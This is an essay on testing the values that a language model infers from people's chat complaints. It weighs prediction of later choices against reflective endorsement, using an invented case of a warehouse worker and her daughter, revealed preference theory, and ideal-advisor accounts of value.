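# Testing values inferred from people's stated concerns: later choices and reflective endorsement

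## What is inferred from a concern, and the ways to check it

Value inference means working out what a person cares about without asking them outright. Psychologists have tried it with essays and social media posts, market researchers with interviews about products, and decision analysts with the worries that stakeholders raise in planning meetings. Language models that can read long conversations make it possible to use chat logs too, in which people say a good deal about what is going wrong in their lives. Some of the resulting inferences will be wrong, and an assistant that misjudges what its user values will give advice that doesn't suit them. One way to check an inference is to see what the person goes on to do. Another is to show the person the inference and ask whether it is right. The two checks can give different results.

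In an invented case, a mother works shifts at a distribution centre. On several evenings over a month, she complains to a chatbot that she is on late shifts again, that she missed her daughter's school match, and that her landlord is raising the rent. She never mentions her values, and nobody asks about them. At the end of the month, the system adds a line to its notes on her: "Being present for family matters more to her than advancement."

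Each of her complaints is a stated concern, a problem or worry that a person describes without being asked about their values. The line in the notes is an inferred value, a claim about what she values that a reader or a model draws from her stated concerns. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security or independence. A preference is narrower because it is about the options on offer, such as her preference for early shifts over late ones next week. It is a stated preference if she says so, and what economists call a revealed preference if she swaps shifts to get it.

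The gap between preferences and values is wide in practice. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked at written feedback in which people explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. Although all the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, a language model classified only 11.4% of the feedback as giving agreement in values as a reason, compared with 55.7% that mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% that mentioned factual accuracy.

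Much of the research uses the list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide how a person or group lives. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory's history. The original 1992 version had 10 values and a 56-item questionnaire, completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined 2012 version has 19 values and a 57-item questionnaire, completed by 6,059 participants in 10 countries. In another questionnaire, with 21 items, respondents read short portraits of people and say how much each one resembles them. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with values that have compatible motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

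In Schwartz's terms, being present for family falls under benevolence, the care of people close to oneself, and advancement falls under achievement. These values sit in opposing parts of the circle, so the theory would predict the conflict described in the notes. The worry about rent belongs mostly to security. A questionnaire would measure these values by asking her directly, but this takes her time and depends on her having some idea of the answer. Working from her complaints avoids both problems but requires a long inferential step.

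### From a complaint to a value

Inferring a value such as "being present for family" from a concern about a missed match means connecting an event to an abstraction. Interviewers have long made such connections by repeatedly asking why something matters. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes the technique for market research. The interviewer starts from a difference between products that the respondent cares about, asks "Why is that important to you?", and asks the same about each answer until the respondent reaches a personal value. In a study of salty snacks, one woman started from flavoured chips. She said she eats less of them because they taste strong, which keeps her from getting fat and gives her a better figure, and that this matters for her self-esteem.

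The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces the idea to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 dissertation at Ohio State University. Hinkle was interested in personal constructs, the distinctions a person uses to make sense of the world, and he argued that the more abstract ones are more likely to resist change. If he was right, that is a reason to look for her most abstract constructs, which should still hold in a year even if her view of next week's rota changes within the week.

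The missed match is easy to trace to a value. It matters because she had promised to be there, and the promise matters because she wants to be around while her daughter is growing up. The late shifts are harder to trace. They might matter because she gets home after bedtime, which again points to family. They might equally matter because the company runs its training in the daytime, and without the training she cannot apply for a supervisor's post, which points to advancement. So one of her three complaints may be evidence for advancement, the value that the system ranked lower. In an interview she could say which reason applies, but someone reading a chat log has to infer it.

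Even in a face-to-face interview, it can be hard to get from a concern to the value behind it. Reynolds and Gutman report that people often have no ready answer when asked why something matters. They suggest asking what would happen if the thing were missing, which they call negative laddering, or asking about a specific occasion. A complaint makes the first approach easier because it already starts from something missing. They also warn that as the questions get more personal, some respondents go silent, talk around the point or redefine the question at a lower level. On their account, the respondent "discovers" a reason that was there all along. A sceptic could reply that a reason invented under repeated questioning would look the same in the transcript.

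A second method, from decision analysis, explicitly starts from people's concerns. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, the analyst Ralph Keeney advises companies planning a pipeline or an offshore development to have worried communities and fishermen state their concerns, and to treat those concerns as values. He counts as a value anything a person really cares about in the decision at hand. The analyst then rewrites each value as an objective with a verb and an object, so that "water quality of an aquifer" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer". A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book, also titled *Value-Focused Thinking*, includes a facilitator's question that comes close to asking for complaints, namely what is wrong with the status quo and why that is a problem.

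Keeney then separates means objectives, which matter only because they serve something else, from fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves. Following safety procedures on a pipeline helps ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents and so serves the fundamental objective of minimising loss of life. He notes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who draw up air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of pollutants. If they asked stakeholders what they valued, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs.

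The distinction changes how one should read the woman's complaint about rent. Suppose the flat is within walking distance of the school, and a rent rise would force a move and add a longer commute to her late shifts. Then keeping the rent affordable is largely a means to being present for her daughter, and a system that files the complaint under "money" misclassifies it. Keeney warns against weighing means alongside the ends they serve, because this counts the same thing twice, and counting complaints by topic can easily lead to that error.

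The newest method is to have a language model identify values from the transcript. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with people's conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025. Of 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. They then prompted a Claude model to name the values the user expressed, each in one to four words, or to answer "none".

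For users, though, the researchers instructed the model to extract only explicitly stated values, out of concern for privacy. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion says that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen the family. The model should list "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even though the user alluded to the difference in cost. For the assistant, the researchers also counted values that its suggestions and framing only implied.

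Under the strict rule, 54.9% of the conversations contained no user value. The most common values were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%), which people want from a cover letter or a piece of code at least as much as from their lives. The line about the woman in the distribution centre would not have qualified, because she complained about a match and a rota without stating a value. She never mentioned advancement, which the system added to the comparison.

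### Why complaints can rank values wrongly

All these methods share a difficulty that is peculiar to concerns. People complain about what they lack. As an illustration, suppose that how much a person complains about a value equals its importance to her multiplied by its present shortfall, meaning how far her life currently falls short of what she wants in that respect:

complaint = importance × shortfall

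These numbers are invented. Family has importance 5 for the woman, but its shortfall is only 1 because she is home most evenings despite her late shifts. Money has importance 2, with a shortfall of 4 because her rent has risen. Health also has importance 5, and she is well.

| Value | Importance | Shortfall | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Money | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Health | 5 | 0 | 0 |

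A system that ranked her values by how much she complains about each would put money first and family second, and would leave out health. In fact, family and health matter most to her, equally, and money matters much less. The system ranks two values in the wrong order whenever the less important one has the larger shortfall and the ratio between the shortfalls is greater than the ratio between the importances. Money's shortfall is four times family's, but family is only two and a half times as important, so the system ranks money above family.

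The same arithmetic can make her values appear to change when they haven't. If a new rota raises the family shortfall from 1 to 2, her complaints about family go from 5 to 10 and overtake those about money. Someone reading two months of logs would report that her priorities had changed, though only her work schedule had.

In principle, dividing complaint by shortfall corrects the distortion, giving 5 for family (5 ÷ 1) and 2 for money (8 ÷ 4). This requires knowing the shortfall from some other source, such as how many evenings she misses or how much of her wage goes on rent. For health, both numbers are zero, so the division has no answer, and no amount of chat can supply one. The same problem affects advancement, the other half of the system's inference. Her silence about it could mean that she doesn't care about promotion, is content with how her career is going, or hasn't had occasion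 to mention it this month.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart gave scarcity a larger role in his scarcity hypothesis, which holds that people place the greatest subjective value on whatever is in relatively short supply. In the illustration, a shortfall makes the woman talk more about money without changing how important it is to her. If Inglehart is right, scarcity also changes that importance, and a long enough spell of worrying about rent would raise her 2 for money to a 3 or a 4. On both accounts she will talk more about money while it is short, so her complaints cannot show which is right, but her behaviour after the worry ends might. If she still gives up evenings for extra pay once she can comfortably afford the rent, that would suggest money has become more important to her.

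There is some evidence that people leave important things unsaid, although it comes from lists rather than complaints. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had already faced. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked all that applied to them, and marked which of the ticked items matched something they had written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly wrote 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked an average of 13.6, of which 6.0 matched objectives they had written and 7.6 did not. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the most important one.

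Students may have ticked items on the printed list that did not really concern them, so the share of omissions could be somewhat inflated. The rankings are harder to explain this way, because students had to place an item among their top few, not merely agree that it was relevant. Bond and colleagues did not examine whether the forgotten objectives were the ones already satisfied, as the illustration would predict. Their students were also trying to write a complete list, on paper with 19 blank lines, so a person venting to a chatbot after a late shift, who isn't trying to be complete, may leave out more.

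Shortfall is only one influence on which concerns people state. Laddering interviewers found that embarrassment keeps people from mentioning some concerns. The setting also matters, because people who open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet will mostly complain about the spreadsheet.

### Asking other readers

There are three ways to check the line in the notes. The first, a reader check, is to give the month of complaints to other people and ask whether the line fits. The second, a later-choice test, is to wait until she faces a decision in which family and advancement conflict and see what she does. The third, an endorsement test, is to show her the line and ask whether she accepts it as hers, as researchers did with the participants in a month-long chatbot study. A more demanding version tests for reflective endorsement, which is acceptance that survives informed and unhurried thought.

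The reader check takes by far the least effort, since it needs only the text and a reader. Huang and colleagues used it on a model's output for 80 conversations, which users had submitted as feedback for research. Six reviewers thought of the values they would have named themselves and judged whether the model's list covered these without inferring too much or too little. They approved the output in 98.8% of cases for the assistant's values, the figure the paper features most prominently. For users' values, the approval rate was 93.8%, give or take 5.6 points, or 75 of the 80 conversations.

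This is a good result, but it supports only a narrow claim. The reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before judging it, and agreeing with an answer is easier than arriving at it independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another. The 93.8% also covers only values that users had put into words, which take little inference to label.

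Even a perfect score would leave open the main question of whether the label describes what the woman values. Reviewers can confirm that the label fits her chat log, but they see the same complaints the system saw and, like the system, find nothing about health or advancement. If the log over-represents money, they have no way to know.

Readers working separately also disagree a great deal. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans, who had completed training and passed a short test, rate 5,211 posts from X on how strongly each expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values, from 0 to 6. For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.201.

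Epstein and colleagues reasonably call the measure extremely conservative. Most ratings are zeros, and if two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree on the other 17 values. Two raters who both see no values agree perfectly but have to be left out of the calculation. Differences in rating points are easier to interpret. An individual's rating differed from the average of the other raters' by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. For caring, the value closest to the woman's feeling for her daughter, the difference was 1.6 points, among the largest of the 19 values.

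Part of the disagreement seems to come from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. If so, an ambitious reviewer would be more likely than an unambitious one to find ambition in a complaint about late shifts.

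They responded by modeling the reader. Unadjusted GPT-4o agreed with individual raters even less than the raters agreed with each other, scoring 0.165. Fine-tuning on posts where raters had largely concurred raised the score to 0.294. Further adjusting for each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334, which is 66% higher than the agreement between two raters. Modeling the reader is a sensible goal for building a social media feed that suits them. But the model's score doubled without anyone learning more about the people who wrote the posts, so higher agreement with readers does not imply more knowledge about the writers. More capable models will presumably raise such scores further without changing this.

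Another weakness of inferring values from text is that people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For Re3Culture, a dataset built by Yao and colleagues, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values behind each answer. Two participants agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the one from China was thinking of social harm, public safety and order. Someone who saw only their conclusions would attribute the same value to both. Yao and colleagues give individual cases but no overall rate, so their work shows that this happens but not how often.

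Another of their experiments bears more directly on claims that rank one value above another, such as "family more than advancement". They gave a language model each participant's answer and the participant's own ranking of values, and asked whether the two were consistent. The model found no conflict in 95.3% of cases. When they swapped the top two values in the ranking and left the answer unchanged, it still found no conflict in 84.5% of cases. This kind of check can therefore miss most rankings whose top two values are in the wrong order. Human judges might do better, though many of the answers probably do not contain enough information for anyone to determine the order.

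A reader check is still worth running before the more demanding tests, because it catches values the system invented. If the system had written that the woman values religious tradition, any reviewer could have pointed out that nothing in the log supports it. But the check can't measure accuracy, because the errors most likely to matter are the ones readers make too.

### What a testable claim has to name

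The later-choice test checks an inferred value against what the woman does, and the endorsement test checks it against what she says. Neither test can show much about a label of the kind the models produce, such as "family bonds". Nearly everybody values family bonds, and it is hard to think of anything she could do that would show the label to be false. An inferred value can fail these tests only if it names a trade-off, a situation and a time.

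The line in the notes partly describes a trade-off, because it ranks family above advancement. It omits how much she would gain and lose, and those amounts can reverse the choice. With the same invented numbers, suppose her employer offers regular overtime that would raise her family shortfall by 1, a loss of 5 × 1 = 5. If the extra pay cuts the money shortfall by 2, she gains 2 × 2 = 4 and should refuse. If it cuts the shortfall by 3, she gains 6 and should accept. Family is two and a half times as important to her as money in both cases. An observer who saw her take the overtime and concluded that she puts money first would make the same mistake as the observer who counted her complaints.

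The situation matters because people order their values differently from one setting to the next. Yao and colleagues gave participants the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and checked whether each person's general profile put pairs of values in the same order as that person's rankings for concrete questions. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the situational rankings into Schwartz's ten categories, and its errors would tend to pull the figure towards chance, so the true correspondence may be better. The shifts between topics are still large. Participants gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115), but gave conformity more weight on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). A claim about what the woman values "in general" may therefore be little help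 in predicting what she will do when a particular job comes up.

The prediction needs a deadline, because without one, a prediction that has not come true could still come true later. Circumstances change too. In five years the daughter will have left school, so if the mother accepted a promotion then, it would not be evidence of her priorities now. The system also has to make its prediction before the choice, because otherwise it may have read about the decision in the log.

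With these details combined, the line in the notes might become "If her employer offers her a supervisor's post within the next six months, at about her present pay and with two more late shifts a week, she will turn it down." Keeping the pay about the same separates her interest in advancement from her need to cover the rent. The claim could easily be wrong, and her employer may never make the offer, in which case the later-choice test would give no result. But she can already say whether she agrees with the prediction. She is unlikely to deny that family matters to her, but she might deny that she would refuse this job on these terms.

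## The case for judging by later choices

If the employer does offer the supervisor's post, the mother will have to give something up whether she takes it or turns it down. But she can complain about missed matches, and tell a researcher that she puts her daughter above her career, without losing an hour's pay. People who would judge an inferred value by later choices start from this difference. If she turns down the job, she has given something up for her priorities, and an observer has better reason to believe in them.

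They also argue that nobody can show an inference to be wrong if it predicts nothing, which was the trouble with labels such as "family bonds". A system could keep such a label for years without finding out that it was mistaken. Psychologists who design tests apply a similar standard, which they call predictive validity. For example, scores on an aptitude test for pilots should predict who passes flight training, and an airline has no use for a test whose scores predict only scores on similar tests.

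Economists have taken the idea furthest. In 1938, Paul Samuelson wrote that utility, the quantity consumers supposedly maximise, was no longer regarded as a psychological concept and could now explain behaviour only circularly. For example, a shopper buys tea because it gives her more utility, and the evidence that it does is that she buys it. Samuelson set out to rebuild consumer theory from observable choices alone, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory.

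In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended a modern form of this position against colleagues who wanted to bring brain scans and psychology into economics. They argued that economists build their models to explain choices, so other kinds of evidence can neither confirm nor refute the models. On their view, economists can use choices to test two models against each other if the models predict different choices, and lose nothing by ignoring the difference between the models if they don't. By this standard, an account of what the woman values is accurate if and only if it predicts what she chooses.

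This is less narrow than it sounds, because many attitudes that seem private affect what people choose. Slides for a talk by the same two economists, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, use David Kreps's 1979 work on the preference for flexibility, which considered choices between menus. Someone who wants to keep their options open will prefer a menu with two options to a menu with either one alone. If the woman gave up some pay for a contract that let her pick early or late shifts each month, she would show that she values flexibility without anyone having to ask her.

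The slides also describe the economist's notion of welfare as a definition, so evidence cannot disprove it and a critic can only replace it with another. But that does not give someone with a different purpose, such as an assistant trying to give suitable advice, a reason to adopt it.

### How choices add up to a ranking

Revealed preference theory needs choices to be consistent, and its basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks option x from a menu that includes y never picks only y from a menu that includes x.

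Suppose the warehouse lets the woman pick one shift from whatever is open that week. When only early and late are open, she picks early. When only late and night are open, she picks late. If all three are open, she can't pick night without breaking the axiom, because she has already picked late over night. She can't pick late either, because she has already picked early over late, so she must pick early. Having picked early when night was also open, she must pick it again when only those two are open. Her choices rank the shifts early, late, night without her having to describe her preferences.

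The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the general result in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. If a person's choices from every menu satisfy the axiom, all the options can be ranked without cycles, and she always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. Real data never cover every menu, but according to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations not yet observed.

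Beck distinguishes this research programme from two stronger claims that go by the same name. One is that economists should accept only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. A later-choice test for inferred values requires only the weaker assumption that choices are good evidence of values, and perhaps better evidence than what people say.

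The test also avoids a circularity in the theory. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that the theory explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour, much the same circle that Samuelson had objected to in utility. The line in the notes came from complaints made before the choice. If it predicts the choice correctly, we learn something about her, because it could have been wrong.

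### Running the test

A tester first writes the inference down as a dated prediction, like the one for the supervisor's post. Neither the woman nor the assistant she talks to should see the prediction. Otherwise, an assistant with "family first" in its notes might dwell on lost evenings when she asks about the job, and so help cause the predicted refusal.

Then the tester waits and records the choices in which the named values conflict. A training course on full pay that ends in time for the school run would not count, because it serves both family and advancement. The tester should decide whether a choice counts before learning which way it went, because it is easy to explain away an awkward choice afterwards as a special case.

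The last step is to compare the predictions with the choices and calculate the match rate, which is the share of predictions that were correct. One woman with one job offer can only give a match rate of 0% or 100%, so the test needs many choices, many people or both. Even a high match rate means little until the tester knows how well a baseline, a method that doesn't use the inference, would have predicted the same choices.

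Suppose that 100 workers at the distribution centre have all talked to the chatbot, and that the employer offers each of them regular evening overtime. From its notes on what each worker values, the system predicts that 90 will take the overtime and 10 will refuse it for the sake of their families. These invented results follow:

| | Took the overtime | Refused it |
|---|---|---|
| System predicted they would take it | 74 | 16 |
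| System predicted they would refuse it | 4 | 6 |

The system was right about 80 of the 100 workers (74 + 6), a match rate of 80%. But 78 of the 100 took the overtime, so predicting that everyone would take it, without reading any chat logs, would have scored 78%. Incremental validity is how much an inferred value improves prediction over what the tester already knew. Here it is two percentage points.

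The system's lead over the baseline could easily be luck. The two methods disagreed about only ten workers, and the system was right about six of them and the baseline about four. If each disagreement had been a coin toss, the system would have had a 38% chance of being right about at least six.

The notes may contain more information than the two-point improvement in the match rate suggests. Six of the ten workers the system singled out refused, compared with 22 of the 100 overall. Asking the system for each worker's probability of refusing, instead of a yes or no, would show this more clearly. But personnel records might have provided the same information. Suppose the ten are exactly the workers with young children who are already on late shifts. A manager could identify them from the records and would also score 80%, so reading people's private conversations would not improve the score.

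The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a tester can get a flattering result by choosing a weak one. A fair baseline would include pay, hours, family circumstances and, where possible, what each person chose last time. Including past choices makes the baseline harder to improve on, since people who took overtime in spring will often take it again in autumn for the same reasons. If adding an inferred value still improves the predictions, it provides information that the records don't.

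### Why one choice fits many values

The first objection to the test is that a single choice may not bear on the value being tested. On Thursday, the woman takes an extra evening shift because the rent is due on Friday. The line in the notes compares family with advancement, so her choice has no bearing on it unless the company promotes people who volunteer for extra shifts. Someone scoring the line might still record the shift as work chosen over family, and therefore as a miss.

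It does say something about family and money. In the illustration used earlier, she weighs each change in a shortfall by the importance of the value concerned. If the shift raises her family shortfall by 1 and cuts her money shortfall by 3, she takes it when

money's importance × 3 > family's importance × 1

which means that family is less than three times as important to her as money. The numbers given earlier meet this condition, but so would those of a woman who cared equally about both, or of one who cared ten times as much about money. The shift rules out only people for whom family is at least three times as important.

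Even this assumes that the observer knows what she believed about her options. Hausman argues that constraints, beliefs and preferences determine a choice together, so nobody can infer the preference from the choice without knowing the other two. His example is Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If choices defined preferences, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping. The woman may likewise believe, wrongly, that her manager dismisses people who refuse extra shifts. In that case, Thursday's choice mostly reflects her fear of losing her job, and the calculation above uses the wrong numbers.

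Constraints cause similar trouble. Hausman imagines a shopper who likes bread best but takes a banana because she cannot afford bread. If the woman has no savings and the landlord will evict her for missing a payment, she cannot both stay at home and keep the flat, though she might rank that option first. Her choice puts no limit on how much family matters to her, because she would have taken the shift whether family was twice as important to her as money or twenty times.

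Habit is harder to classify. She may have said yes to every extra shift for six years and no longer think about it. Economists can count this habit among her preferences because, as Hausman notes, their term can cover everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. That is fine for predicting how many people will work on Thursday. But the line in the notes is about what she treats as important, and a habit of saying yes may have little to do with that.

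People can make the same choice for different motives. Someone who takes a shift might want the money, or might be covering for a colleague whose child is ill. Sen observes that an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant will all appear to be maximising their own utility if each chooses consistently. Drawing on a paper he wrote in 1973, he says that the revealed preference approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preferences other than choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

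The same problems affect choices that match the prediction. If she turned down the supervisor's post because she dislikes the manager, the system would get credit for a correct prediction even though its account of her reasons was wrong.

Defenders of revealed preference can count a person's beliefs as part of the circumstances of the choice, so that her preference is for taking the shift when she thinks she would lose her job by refusing. Beck reports the philosopher Francesco Guala's objection that this brings back the psychological concepts the theory was meant to remove. There is also a practical problem, because the easiest way to learn what she believed about her manager is to ask her, and someone who distrusts what people say would then be relying on it to interpret the choice.

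### What more choices can settle

A better answer is to use more than one choice. Suppose the employer later offers overtime at lower pay, which would again raise her family shortfall by 1 but cut her money shortfall by only 2, and she refuses. Family must then be more than twice as important to her as money. If she was free to refuse Thursday's shift, she showed by accepting it that family is less than three times as important. The ratio is then between 2 and 3, and further offers could narrow that range.

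The choices have to vary to do this. If she takes twenty more shifts at Thursday's rate, all in weeks when the rent is due, they only repeat the first result. A shift in a week when the rent is already paid would be more informative. So would her response to the offer of an extra shift after the manager had promised in writing that nobody would lose their job for refusing, because that would separate her priorities from her fear. Beck argues more generally that an account of someone's preferences and beliefs that fits many choices rules out many possible explanations of how they decide, even though it gives only a thin explanation of any single choice.

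Varied choices take time to collect, however. Sen pointed out that if a person chooses one way in March and the other way in June, an observer cannot easily tell inconsistency from a change of taste. He also doubted that single acts were the right unit to study, because people like variety for its own sake. The woman may have to choose between family and advancement only once every few years, so her priorities have plenty of time to change between offers. Researchers can collect choices faster by offering small lotteries or invented jobs, but these are less like the decisions that matter to her.

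Observing more choices does not help if they are all made under the same constraint. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep her nerves down. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days will conclude that she always prefers coffee, and seeing another hundred ordinary days would not correct the mistake.

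The rent could have the same effect. Suppose the woman is short of money every month throughout the test and takes every extra shift she can get. She might put money first, or she might put family first but be unable to afford to act on it. Both accounts predict that she will take the shifts, so both have a match rate of 100%, and neither improves on the other.

Gul and Pesendorfer's argument implies that an economist can ignore the difference between the two accounts, which is correct for forecasting how many shifts she will work at her present rent. But an assistant has to consider the difference if, for example, she asks whether to move somewhere cheaper and further from the warehouse. The first account favours staying where the shifts are, and the second favours moving and working fewer evenings. The accounts predict different choices at a lower rent, which she hasn't had.

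Some defenders of revealed preference would therefore define her preference by what she would choose if the rent fell. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a preference, so the theory loses its main attraction, its reliance on observable behaviour alone. Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs, and a disposition can exist without showing, as a glass can be fragile although nobody has dropped it. If he is right, there is a fact about what she would do if the rent were lower, but a tester who records only her choices will not learn it while the rent stays the same.

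## The case for judging by reflective endorsement

The quickest way to learn what the woman would do at a lower rent is to ask her. People who trust only choices will object that she gives up nothing by answering. Supporters of the endorsement test reply that her considered answer is more than a substitute for a choice she hasn't faced yet. They hold that a value differs from an urge because the person endorses it, so her acceptance is part of what makes the line in the notes true. If she thinks it over properly and still says that putting family before advancement doesn't describe her, the line is wrong, even if it predicts every shift she works.

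This way of separating values from urges owes a lot to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which is covered in lecture notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order desire. In a second-order volition, the person also wants the first-order desire to move them to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug.

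Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants to resist his craving but can't. The other, whom he calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants the craving. Both take the drug every time, so a test based on later choices would not distinguish them. But the unwilling addict can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own.

The woman's habit of saying yes to extra shifts could fit either case. If she has been trying for years to say no, a system that infers from the habit that she values work has treated a habit she is trying to break as evidence of what she values.

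Frankfurt was writing about free will, and the philosopher David Lewis applied a similar idea to value itself. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposes that values are exactly what we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's own description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". The requirement of ideal conditions lets Lewis analyse value in terms of our attitudes while accepting that we can be wrong about it, so what the woman says at the end of a late shift can be mistaken.

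### The informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes ideal conditions in more detail. He imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of their own psychology, history and circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. This informed version of A, called A+, then says what they would want A to want if they were in A's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie and the milk he wants is not.

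A+ is an adviser rather than a model to copy, because A+ may want quite different things for themselves. A+ already has all the information there is and so wants no more, but might well want A to look for some. Similarly, a version of the woman who knew the local housing market perfectly might have moved last year, but her advice has to suit the actual woman, who didn't move and now has rent to pay.

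Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She explains that they appeal partly because someone who knew what each of their possible lives would be like could compare lives that otherwise seem impossible to compare, such as life as a supervisor and life as a mother who is home every evening. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal to the intuitions that nothing can be valuable for a person if it could never motivate them, and that our motives improve when we know the facts.

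The first intuition explains why an expert cannot simply overrule the woman. Suppose a psychologist says that she values family above everything, but nothing she could learn or imagine would bring her to care about it. It is hard to see how the value would be hers. Rosati is a leading defender of the requirement that a person's good be something the person can care about.

But Railton does not go as far as the endorsement view's strongest supporters. He thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist would give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth because the laws of physics make it one fifth, and the physicist's opinion has no effect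 on the uranium. If inferred values work the same way, the woman's considered answer would be excellent evidence of what she values, whereas on the view that starts from Frankfurt, her acceptance is part of the fact about what she values.

The two positions lead to different conclusions when all the other evidence supports the line and she still rejects it after careful thought. She may be misreading herself under the first position, but under the second, if her reflection was sound, the line isn't true.

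Railton's theory is about what is good for someone, but the line in the notes is about what the woman values now. Lonnie doesn't want clear fluids yet, even though they would be good for him. Similarly, a wiser version of the woman might report what it would be good for her to care about rather than what she already cares about. To check an inference, reflection should correct her mistakes about the claim and her situation without giving her new priorities.

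Iason Gabriel gave reflective endorsement a related role in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. This is a standard for rules that apply to many people. A rule can meet it without describing anyone's values correctly, and a note about one woman's priorities can be accurate even if nobody else would endorse them.

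### Four different answers

In practice, "Do you accept this as yours?" can mean several things. Assent is agreement that a statement sounds right. Recognition is the judgment that it describes oneself as one is, and approval is wanting to be like that. Reflective endorsement, as before, is acceptance that holds up under proper thought. The woman could answer differently each time:

| Response | Question | Her answer |
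|---|---|---|
| Assent | Does this sound right? | Yes |
| Recognition | Is this you? | Not really |
| Approval | Do you want to be like this? | Yes, I wish I were |
| Reflective endorsement | After a week's thought, do you accept it as yours? | Only until she leaves school |

She gives the first answer on her phone at the end of a late shift. She is tired and the sentence is kind, so she might have agreed to almost anything pleasant about being a mother. Experiments with false feedback can test that possibility. The second question makes her think about what she has been doing, and she remembers asking her manager twice about the supervisor's post and telling nobody at home. Her third answer describes an ideal, since she believes a good mother would put her daughter first.

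During the week, she works out that her daughter has five years of school left and that her employer will still need supervisors after that. She accepts the ranking, but only for those five years. A company that reports how many users agreed with its notes therefore has to say whether it asked them about their priorities for now or for their lives as a whole.

A second-order desire is a desire about what to want, but Frankfurt's example of the doctor shows that approving of a desire is not enough. The woman might like being someone who misses her daughter on late shifts and still want the promotion to come first when the two conflict. A better question would be "When you can't have both the promotion and time with your daughter, do you want time with her to come first?"

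She also needs to feel some pull towards family. Railton remarks that we would disbelieve someone who claimed to value honesty but never felt any urge to be honest when it was easy. If she never came home early on evenings when she easily could, her approval would be closer to admiration for other people's priorities.

Judging by approval can also miss values that a person has. A mother who thinks ambition is unbecoming in mothers may disown her own, however much it matters to her. Railton warns against this sort of wishful thinking, since some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unappealing things to flourish. To find such values, a tester has to make them easy to admit.

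### What reflection would have to include

Before the woman judges the inference, the system should show her the complaints it used and tell her that she never mentioned promotion. Otherwise, she can judge only whether the conclusion appeals to her. Once she has seen the evidence, she can add information missing from the log, for example that she resents the late shifts partly because the company runs its training in the daytime.

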